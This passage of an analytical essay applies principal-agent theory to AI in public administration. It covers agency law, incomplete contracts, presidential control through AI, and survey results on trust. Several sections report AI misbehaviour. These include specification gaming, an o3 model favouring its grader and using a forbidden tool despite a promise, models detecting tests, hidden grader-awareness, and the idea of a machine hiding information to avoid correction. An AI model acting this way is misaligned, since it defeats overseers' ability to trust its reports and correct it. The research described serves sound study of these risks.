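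The remedy is different, though. The retired doctor's contract worked because it changed how she read the files, and a bonus might similarly persuade the caseworker to read the reports, but it won't improve the program. If a program succeeds with probability 0.7 whatever the agency pays, the incentive constraint has no effect. The agency must instead find out, before it buys the program, whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.5, which is a problem of hidden information that the doctor's contract was not meant to solve.

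Wuttke and colleagues treat the policymakers and senior administrators who decide whether to adopt AI and what it may do as a unified principal. This seems optimistic, because agencies already had several principals and software can add another. An AI agent in a benefit office follows its developer's training, the agency's limits and a caseworker's request, and these may conflict.

The assumption that both parties know the game and act rationally only partly fits AI systems. Training pushes a system towards a specified objective, but as Wuttke and colleagues note, people who know the objective may not know what the system will do in an unfamiliar case. The agency could work out in advance how the doctor would respond to any pair of wages, but nobody can work out in advance how a deep learning model will respond to a kind of claim that was not in its training data.

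Wuttke and colleagues concede that governments often have to accept a vendor's standard product and may lose the staff who could replace it. By their own account, then, the assumption of a take-it-or-leave-it offer often fails, although the vendor, not the program, does the bargaining.

Wuttke and colleagues connect these difficulties to a dilemma that Kenneth Abbott and three colleagues described in 2020. A principal wants a competent agent, but an agent far more competent than its principal is hard to check or overrule. Weber had said much the same about politicians and their officials. With AI, Wuttke and colleagues expect officials to have trouble assessing how the software decides and taking back the work, and citizens to have trouble contesting the results. They call this "failure by success" because a government will give more work to software that performs well and become more dependent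 on it.

### Remedies designed for people

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also applies the theory to machines but doubts that its usual remedies will work. Kolt, a law professor, combines the economic theory with agency law, the rules courts have developed for people who act on behalf of others.

Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in which a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The user does not specify which website to use, which customers to target or what sales methods are acceptable. Under American agency law, a human agent is expected to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal meant. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

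Agency law also requires loyalty. For example, a human agent may not use a client's confidential information for other purposes. An AI agent can break this rule without any self-interest if the company that built it uses the client's data to train new models.

Human agents usually need the principal's consent before they pass work to someone else. An AI agent may be able to create other AI agents, and Kolt asks whether these should report to the AI agent that created them or to the person who gave the original instruction. In a benefit office, an AI agent with 200 claims might give 50 to each of four others. If they reported only to the first AI agent, the caseworker might see little more than a list of closed claims.

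So far the old problems carry over, but Kolt finds that the old solutions mostly do not:

- **Incentives.** AI agents do not by default care about money. A developer could perhaps make one care about its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that the incentive was supposed to cure.
- **Monitoring.** AI agents can work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow. Like Green, Kolt doubts that people can reliably check a system built to outperform them.
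- **Enforcement.** A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue or damage the agent's reputation. Fines and disgrace mean nothing to software, and switching it off may be very expensive for an office that depends on it.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a bad motive, while a customer service program that misstates the company's policy lacks competence. This distinction is useful but may not hold for all software, since Kolt acknowledges limited but growing evidence that some AI agents pursue something like self-interest.

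### Control without incentives

If rewards and punishments do not work on software, a government could limit in advance how the software operates, as Congress does with agencies when it sets their procedures. Colin McCubbins proposes this in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. He was a privacy engineer at Google when he wrote the paper, and he borrowed its title from the 1987 article on procedures that his father, Mathew McCubbins, wrote with Noll and Weingast.

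His argument begins with a difference between officials and algorithms. Officials have intentions, so an overseer can demand their reasons and punish bad ones. An algorithm only computes, and even its engineers may be unable to explain a result. Publishing the source code helps less than people expect, because the result also depends on the data, how somebody cleaned it, and the other programs that handled it along the way. Colin McCubbins would therefore regulate the whole environment in which agencies build and run their software:

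- Agencies would assemble their systems from components that a central body had already checked.
- Every dataset would have labels for its source, contents and sensitivity, and the labels would stay attached when somebody copied the data.
- Rules written in code would check each job and stop any that broke them.
- The environment would store exact versions of the software and, for a time, the data, so that a reviewer could repeat a run.

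A rule against using nationality to score benefit applications could have stopped the Dutch tax administration's risk model before it scored anyone. The rule might not have stopped a model that used a substitute for nationality, such as a list of neighbourhoods where many immigrants live.

The proposal would have done less about Robodebt. Unless somebody had written a rule against income averaging, the environment would have run it perfectly, and the officials who wanted the savings had no reason to ask for such a rule. But the Ombudsman could have rerun the calculation instead of relying on the officials' description of it.

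Colin McCubbins admits that such an environment would be expensive and slow to build, and that translating a policy into code is often subjective. The central body would also be an agent, with its own budget and its own opinion of which data are sensitive. Unlike a public comment period, a check run inside a government computer alerts nobody outside unless the government publishes the results.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also think that penalties cannot hold software to account. They conclude that governments should never treat it as responsible for anything. A bureaucracy relies on officials' lasting dislike of losing rank, income or liberty to keep them in line. A designer can make a program respond to penalties too, but its developer, its operator or a hacker can remove that response at any time.

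A statistical score shows how different such a response is from a human one. Suppose a program knows the probability *p* that a claim is valid, and the agency counts a wrong refusal as a loss of 2 and a wrong award as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 2*p* if the program refuses the claim and 1 − *p* if it awards the benefit. It should therefore award the benefit when

1 − *p* < 2*p*, or *p* > 1/3.

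If the agency raises the penalty for wrong refusals from 2 to 4, the threshold falls to one fifth. The "penalty" is only an instruction to the program, so the agency does not have to pay extra for the risk of incurring it, as it would with the doctor.

Weber wanted officials to object to a bad order before carrying it out. A program that averages incomes will not do this, so software is not his ideal official, although it might otherwise seem to be. Schmitz and Bryson add, following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and help keep a government stable. An agency that replaces many of them with one system could lose this protection.

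Schmitz and Bryson compare AI to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy. They argue that it increases what the organisation can do, but that people should decide what to do with it. They set three conditions for its use. A human must be accountable for every decision it affects, people must be able to verify its outputs, and it must not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability. The accountable person also needs real discretion, so an official who can only take the blame, like the Detroit police officers who had not chosen their facial recognition system, does not meet the first condition.

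Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can verify outputs without understanding how the software works. If the software marks the disputed points in two documents, a reader can check the result by comparing the documents. This is true of many office tasks, but Schmitz and Bryson go too far when they suggest that such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy. If a score predicts that a claimant will still be unable to work in a year, nobody can check that prediction today. The agency can find out how often earlier predictions came true, but this is little help to an official who has to take responsibility for one claimant.

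The view that software has no incentives seems right for fixed rules and statistical scores, but incentives still matter because people choose the rule, sell the score or benefit from the errors. Michigan's agency kept the penalties from false fraud findings, and the companies in the Medicare trial earn money for each denial that stands. Principal–agent theory can explain those problems without assuming that the software itself has incentives.

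### What an instruction leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the problem lies in the instruction. Economists and lawyers have long known that no contract covers everything. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or a delivery of rotten peas.

People who write objectives for AI systems have the same difficulty. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, expecting it to learn to win. The program instead learned to score highly by circling targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

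| Why contracts are incomplete | Why objectives are wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot foresee every situation | The designers cannot foresee every situation |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Working out and programming more cases costs too much |
| Nobody can describe some things clearly or prove them in court | Nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn some goals |
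| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the objective when they know more |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in objectives are routine and mostly unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Take the AI agent that cleared 200 incomplete claims by marking some as withdrawn, and suppose that ten of the people who had not replied were in hospital. It could instead have kept trying to reach everyone, which would have closed 185 claims properly and left 15 open. If the office values a properly closed claim at 1 and counts a wrongly closed one as a loss of 5, the two methods compare as follows:

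| Method | Claims closed (the written objective) | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everyone who does not reply as withdrawn | 200 | 190 − 50 = 140 |
| Keep trying to reach them | 185 | 185 |

The written objective favours the worse method. The office could add a penalty for closing hospital patients' claims, but only if somebody thought of those patients. Next month the problem may be people whose letters went to an old address.

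A human caseworker with the same instruction would probably not need the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its objective does not mention vases. A person whose contract pays only for carrying boxes will walk round the vase, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call an unwritten obligation like avoiding the vase an implied term.

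Telling the robot never to break anything would not solve the problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, most onlookers would want the carrier to ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine would have to predict how a community would judge an action in context and assign a penalty to actions it would condemn.

They also consider the objection that a machine cannot have a conflict of interest with its designer, because the designer chose its goal. They reply that the machine pursues the goal as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. If it does, each does better by its own standard at the other's expense, even if the machine is quite simple. A more advanced machine might also withhold information to prevent anyone from changing its objective.

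This view preserves more of the theory than one might expect. The multitask model, for example, implies that an office should reward an AI agent less for closing claims if the office cannot also reward it for treating claimants properly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a use for signalling. A machine loses more from a correction, as measured by its own objective, if that objective is far from what its user wants. Willingness to request human input could therefore signal a well-chosen objective, although a machine might learn to request it only when the answer would make little difference.

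The vase example is dated in one respect, because its robot knows nothing about vases, while today's AI agents have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. An agent that marked hospital patients' claims as withdrawn could probably explain, if asked, why this was unfair. It is less certain that this knowledge would affect what it did.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles an incentive contract, but a bonus gives a doctor a reason to work carefully without changing her preferences, whereas training changes the model itself. The scoring has usually ended by the time an agency uses the model.

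In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training also teaches a model to aim, in effect, for what its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run without safety training.

This is hard to test because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks they were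 taught the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader before the users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, though less reliably for users. When they applied it to o3, they found that it increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The model's choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

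They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The researchers swapped these preferences for the other copy.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
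|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so the experiment did not teach it to break the promise. In one example, which the researchers picked as a clear case, the model wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that using the tool would be "explicit deception", then used it anyway. It had evidently learned the norm that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to learn, but gave it little weight.

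This weakens the claim that rewards and punishments have no effect on software. The late model's behavior depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward, and the standard theory requires little more than that of an agent. The model also acted to satisfy whoever was scoring it, rather like the English hospitals that met their target for new eye patients by cancelling follow-up appointments.

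But the experiment does not show that the model wanted approval as a person might. The researchers' measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that uses it to achieve something else, and it does not depend on whether the model has feelings. The result also does not mean that an agency could manage software with bonuses. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by retraining it rather than by stating the grader's preference in an instruction, partly because a capable model may take such a statement for a test.

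It is also hard to say how often an AI agent in a benefit office would behave like this. The evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. An agency would normally buy a model that had also received safety training. The additional training on documents may have had effects the researchers did not look for.

Other models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues tested two models whose training by another organisation, Redwood Research, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. Both sided with the grader more than the original versions did, one of them much more. The researchers also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

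Whether software has aims of its own therefore depends on the software. A formula for halving a claimant's earnings has none, but an agency would be unwise to assume the same of an AI agent trained with reinforcement learning.

### Copies, logs and hidden reasons

Software may be easier to monitor than people in one important way. A manager who suspects a caseworker of being harsh towards foreign claimants cannot ask her to decide the same claims again with different nationalities and no memory of the first time. The manager can run almost the same test on a program. If the agency runs 10,000 old claims twice, changing only the nationality, and 300 decisions change, it has evidence of discrimination without knowing how the program works.

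The experiment on o3 depended on the same advantage, since it gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs and compared them, which nobody could do with an official. An agency can also test a program on old claims before using it to estimate how likely it is to succeed, while an applicant for a caseworker's job might conceal their own chances of success.

To gain these advantages, the agency needs the right to run the tests, which the courts in Wisconsin did not have with COMPAS, and the exact version of the program that made the decisions. Colin McCubbins points out that agencies and suppliers keep changing their data and software, and that a tiny change in the input can sometimes reverse a result. The agency may therefore learn little about this year's decisions from last year's test.

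AI agents also raise a problem that fixed rules do not, because some models can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 treated one of their scenarios as a test and wrote the kind of code it inferred the testers wanted. Suppose an AI agent makes mistakes in 1 per cent of claims that look like a test and 8 per cent of real ones. The agency would find about ten mistakes in 1,000 test claims and might be satisfied. If it rechecked 200 real claims, chosen at random after the AI agent had processed them, it would find about 16. This problem, which also arises with human agents, removes some of the advantage of testing software cheaply.

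Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal their reasons. The late o3 model, for example, often mentioned the grader when it broke its promise. But a model can also act on a belief without stating it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of its Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. In these cases, neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

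Schmitz and Bryson note that people's reasons are often hidden too. An agency that rejects software only because it is opaque should therefore ask how much it knows about how its staff decide.

Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, since they could keep up with the speed and volume of the work. How well this works depends on whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If an AI agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and an independent monitor catches 80 per cent of the errors, ten remain. If the monitor comes from the same model and shares most of its blind spots, it might catch only 20 per cent and leave 40. The agency would then have fewer errors but might be far too confident in the results. The auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly only after the factories stopped choosing and paying them, which suggests that an agency should not let a software supplier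 provide the monitor for the supplier's own product.

### How the assumptions fit four kinds of agent

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all software alike. Software that applies a fixed rule fits the standard model worst, while an AI agent in some ways fits it almost as well as an official does.

| Assumption | Human official | Fixed rule | Statistical score | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
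| The agent's action affects the principal | Yes | Yes, in every office at once | Yes, if the score decides the case or officials follow it | Yes, often through a long series of actions |
| The principal cannot see the action | Largely true | False for anyone who can read the code | Outputs are easy to test, but the reasons may be obscure | Logs record the steps, but the reasons may be hidden and tests may mislead |
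| The agent's preferences differ from the principal's | Often, though many officials share the agency's aims | It has none, but its designers do | It has none, but it may predict the wrong outcome | Disputed; training can make it favour its grader over its user |
| One unified principal sets the terms | Rarely | Rarely; whoever controls the code has the most influence | Rarely; one party may choose the outcome to predict and another the threshold | Rarely; the developer, the agency and the user all give it instructions |
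| Both parties know the game and act rationally | Roughly | It follows its instructions and cannot respond to the game | It fits past data and cannot respond to the game | It can reason about the rules, but the principal cannot reliably predict what it will do |
| The principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Only within pay scales, employment law and the job market | The program does not bargain, but its supplier may | The program does not bargain, but its supplier may | It does not bargain over pay, but its supplier may, and replacing it can be expensive |

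## Who gains political control when software replaces officials

An agency loss is always a loss to a particular principal, so software that removes the loss for one principal may increase it for another. Suppose a minister orders the benefit agency to refuse 100 claims that it should pay under the legislature's act. Caseworkers who know the act refuse 40 and pay 60. The 60 payments are a loss to the minister, and the 40 refusals are a loss to the legislature.

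| The minister's order | Who carries it out | Minister's loss | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 100 valid claims | Caseworkers, who refuse 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Refuse 100 valid claims | Obedient software | 0 | 100 |
| Pay 100 valid claims | Caseworkers, who refuse 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pay 100 valid claims | Obedient software | 0 | 0 |

Software that follows instructions exactly benefits both the minister and the legislature when they agree, but when they disagree it benefits only whoever instructs it. The standard model cannot show this because it has only one principal.

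### A president's preferences in every office

In the United States, the theory of the unitary executive holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the main obstacle to this control has always been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the president wants. President Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen".

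Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks AI could remove this obstacle. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would check their memos and recommendations against it. A president can usually follow only 20 or 30 issues closely, but the model could produce a presidential position on anything, including wetlands permits and the labelling of organic food. To keep it accurate, staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and ask for corrections.

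Rozenshtein told the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith in an interview, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that officials might have to clear their decisions with this "oracle" before acting. Software could also decide individual cases. If it scored every asylum application, one president could set the threshold so high that nobody qualified and the next could lower it again, both without having to persuade asylum officers.

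Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes, particularly if they keep changing. Discussion between agencies also brings up facts the president did not know, which a model of the president's existing views might miss. Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to do better than the existing chain of subordinates. Suppose an order passes through five levels of officials, and each carries out 90 per cent of what the level above wanted. The lowest level then carries out 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what the president wanted. A model that was right 75 per cent of the time would do better than that, but worse than a close aide who is right 90 per cent of the time. Rozenshtein therefore expects the model to matter most for obscure decisions far from the White House.

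Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that a president's power depends on expert, experienced and well-managed agency staff as well as on control over agencies. An agency that replaced its experts with software that reliably followed instructions might carry out poor decisions faster, unless the software could supply the missing expertise.

So far this is mostly a forecast. In his lecture, Rozenshtein gave one current example, in which the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. But in the interview he called the team's efforts "abortive" and did not know how far they had got. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, May 2026) acknowledged that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive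 branch works.

### The value of officials who can refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that a liberal democracy depends on some resistance by officials. Officials who object, delay or demand reasons make it harder for leaders, even elected ones, to act hastily or tyrannically. Principal–agent theory, by contrast, usually treats such resistance as a problem.

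O'Keefe and colleagues describe what the government would lose by replacing officials with software. The law protects officials who refuse to break it, and a later government may prosecute those who obey an unlawful order. Officials also have moral views of their own, and some tell the press or Congress about abuses, as happened with the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. None of these checks applies to software unless somebody builds in a substitute, and its owners will normally design it to keep secrets.

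Automation moves discretion from many caseworkers to a few designers, which can make an unlawful scheme less likely to be exposed. Suppose a scheme needs the cooperation of 1,000 caseworkers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it to a journalist. Somebody will almost certainly report it. If the scheme needs only ten designers, each with the same independent chance, the probability that anyone reports it falls to about 10 per cent.

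Real officials do not decide independently, and many go along with bad orders. Dutch officials signed the repayment demands that ruined families, and when Sandra Palmen objected, her superiors did not follow her advice. Officials' ability to refuse is therefore an unreliable safeguard, but an unlawful government still needs some effort to overcome it.

Designers might build software that refuses some orders. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress or automatically obey court orders. Rozenshtein supports research on "law-following" AI but points out that nobody has settled how to teach a model what following the law means. A president who controls the training could also remove any refusal that became inconvenient, whereas silencing thousands of officials requires intimidating or replacing them.

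Livermore thinks human control requires institutions where people can argue with colleagues, question superiors and sometimes change the decision. Keeping isolated workers in the process to click "approve" preserves that control only formally. Livermore calls government "algocracy" when algorithms support such institutions and "algoarchy" when algorithms have eliminated them.

How much automation Livermore would accept depends on the task:

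| Task | What automation could improve | What it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Buying goods and services | It could reduce corruption | Officials' power to respond to local pressure and form alliances that challenge the government |
| Criminal sentencing | Less would depend on which judge or prosecutor a defendant gets | Room to respond to changing public views or help disadvantaged defendants |
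| Disability benefits | Decisions could be faster and more consistent | A caseworker's power to respond to a claimant's experience |
| Environmental permits | Reviews could be faster and more consistent | Officials' response to informal local concerns and the combined effects of several projects |

Livermore thinks more automation is defensible in Albanian procurement, where Diella is the virtual minister, because corruption there is a recognised problem and most of the work seems technical. But a government could choose criteria that shut out its opponents' supporters. Livermore contrasts an official who gives a contract to a relative with one who uses contracts to bring a new community into politics. Software may not be able to tell these apart, but auditors might struggle too.

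Discretion lets a caseworker respond to a claimant's experience, but it also let Dutch officials give a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. An official's power to object openly to a rule, with reasons that others can examine, is therefore easier to defend than a power to make quiet exceptions.

### The mandate of elected leaders

People who want more obedient officials can reply that voters elected the president, not the bureaucracy. If officials can defeat a policy that won an election, the election matters less. Environmental Protection Agency staff did something like this in 1981 by increasing enforcement after Reagan took office.

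The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gives this argument considerable authority. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at the president's will. It quoted James Madison, who in 1789 described a "chain of dependence" in which officers of every grade depend on the president, and the president on the community. This chain of delegation has a single principal, the president, between the voters and the officials. The Court added that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, which is roughly what Weingast and Moran thought they had found at the same commission.

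Three justices dissented, partly because the Constitution has no provision on removing officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling left open how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but it relied on history rather than the economists' argument that independence makes promises about inflation credible.

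The government had already acted against resistance among career staff. In February 2026 it published the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, a rule that makes it easier to dismiss people in jobs that influence policy. Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, a law firm's summary, quotes the rule's aim of removing staff who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) notes that the rule cites "widespread reports" of such resistance. Such reports do not show how common resistance is, and a manager may call it resistance when an official says an order is illegal.

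Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether so much presidential control would necessarily be bad. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine their opponents having the same power, and compared the question to asking whether they like dictatorship. Goldsmith did not see why this would be dictatorship if voters elect the president and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that it is unclear how to make AI obey the law, or whether Congress could regulate it well enough to ensure that it does. Rozenshtein also described another view of democracy, in which the president, Congress and the bureaucracy together represent the public better than the president alone.

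The mandate argument is most convincing when officials obstruct a lawful policy on which the president campaigned. It is less convincing when a model infers a position on organic labelling that neither the voters nor the president has considered. It fails when the order conflicts with an act of the legislature, which voters also elected. For example, officials who refused to average incomes in Robodebt would have been upholding a democratic decision.

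### Whoever selects and drafts

Both sides of this dispute assume that the software would do what the leader wants. But the leader's information might also pass through software. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects AI to increase presidential power mainly by sending information up to one system in the Oval Office, rather than by sending the president's views down. DiNapoli also warns that such a system might flatter the president, and asks whether a president who always followed its advice would have given up a constitutional duty.

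Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that leaders may keep the right to decide but lose much of their control to whatever selects and drafts the documents they read. The argument draws on three episodes from imperial China:

- **Punishing dissent.** In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later punished officials who had contradicted him, so others learned not to tell the emperor the truth. Niu sees a parallel in training that rewards a model for agreeing with its users.
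- **Choosing what arrives.** Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained power over which reports the emperor saw first. Software that searches thousands of documents and passes on a few has a similar influence.
- **Writing the first draft.** After the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380, secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could reject it but rarely had time to write another. An AI system that drafts decisions puts a minister in the same position.

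Leaders can lose control over policy even when they are diligent and the software has no aims of its own. Suppose a minister receives 40 AI-written drafts a day, and 2 per cent contain a serious mistake. Checking a draft against the original documents takes an hour, and correcting a mistake later takes 20 hours. Each hour of checking therefore saves only 0.4 hours on average, so the minister signs without checking. Over 250 working days, the minister signs 10,000 drafts, about 200 of them with serious mistakes. Anyone who can influence the drafts can then influence policy with little risk of discovery.

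The officials Weber described had this kind of power over their political masters long before AI. A minister with several advisers may hear one contradict another, but if every adviser relies on the same AI system, they may all miss the same document.

Niu's mechanism also exposes a weakness in the scheme Rozenshtein describes. Somebody has to choose which decisions the president reviews, and the president cannot correct decisions left out of the sample. A president who gained control over millions of officials might therefore lose some of it to the few people who maintain the model.

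### What quiet records can show

Niu looked for signs of this problem in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, testing whether AI failures are less likely to become public as a government puts more of its services online. Niu measured online services with a United Nations index from 0 to 1, and public failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from news reports. The analysis controlled for fixed differences between countries and a steady trend over time.

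A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident in a country the following year. With only 80 observations, this estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second method gives an estimate that is narrowly significant, but it can use only the six countries with incidents in some years but not others.

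Even a precise estimate would not show that governments were hiding failures. If one government has ten failures and another has two, but the public learns of only one from each, both have one failure on record. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish a government that has fewer failures from one that discloses fewer of them. The database also includes failures by private companies, which may have little to do with how a government handles its own documents.

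Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per person, and describes this as a result for years with an incident. But the estimate uses all 80 observations, including years without incidents, so it does not cleanly separate whether failures become public from how many there are.

Niu also cites Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal as failures that built up quietly in highly digitised states. Robodebt only partly fits this description, because Australian newspapers were reporting false debts almost three years before the government stopped relying on income averaging alone. The problem was public, but ministers and officials had reasons not to act.

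The history and the mechanism are stronger than the statistics. However, Niu chose the historical cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often leaders lose control in this way. Some of Niu's remedies would be useful even if the problem is rare. For example, a benefit system could record which documents it left out of a case file and why, and agencies could require a written counterargument before an important decision. Both remedies would take time, and agencies often adopt software to save time.

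### How citizens respond

Voters are the first principals in the chain, and their view of automation may differ from a president's. Wuttke and colleagues studied public attitudes in a survey experiment with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysed responses from 1,198 of them. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might handle decisions, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. After each one, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions on seven-point scales.

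| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work, with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.50 |
| The same benefits, but the state has become dependent on AI | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |
| The same benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | Lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| The same benefits, but nobody can see how the AI decides | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |

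Describing the benefits raised trust but also made people feel less in control. Dependency had a much larger effect, raising the share who felt a lack of control from 45.4 to 81.6 per cent. In the three versions with a risk, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of answers favoured less government use of AI.

Because respondents read randomly assigned versions, the differences in the text very probably caused the differences in their answers. Which part of the text caused them is less clear. The version with officials mentioned tedious work, mistakes and long delays, while the version with benefits described a fast and accurate service. No version described an equally good service run by people, so some of the extra trust may be a response to speed rather than AI.

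The risk versions were also severe. In the tax vignette about dependency, the authority had laid off many auditors and could not find the cause of systematic errors. The one about challenging decisions described the result as a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The experiment did not include a secretive office staffed by human officials, which readers would probably also dislike.

Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently to a real service, and that their online panel was not a random sample of the population. They suggest that governments could win trust through efficiency and later lose it as people notice the risks. The experiment makes this plausible but did not follow anyone over time. People's sense of control can also differ from their actual control. Someone may feel powerless before a machine whose mistakes are easy to appeal, or feel secure with a friendly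 caseworker who has no power to help. The researchers also did not ask whether people would rather give that control to elected leaders, career officials or the courts.
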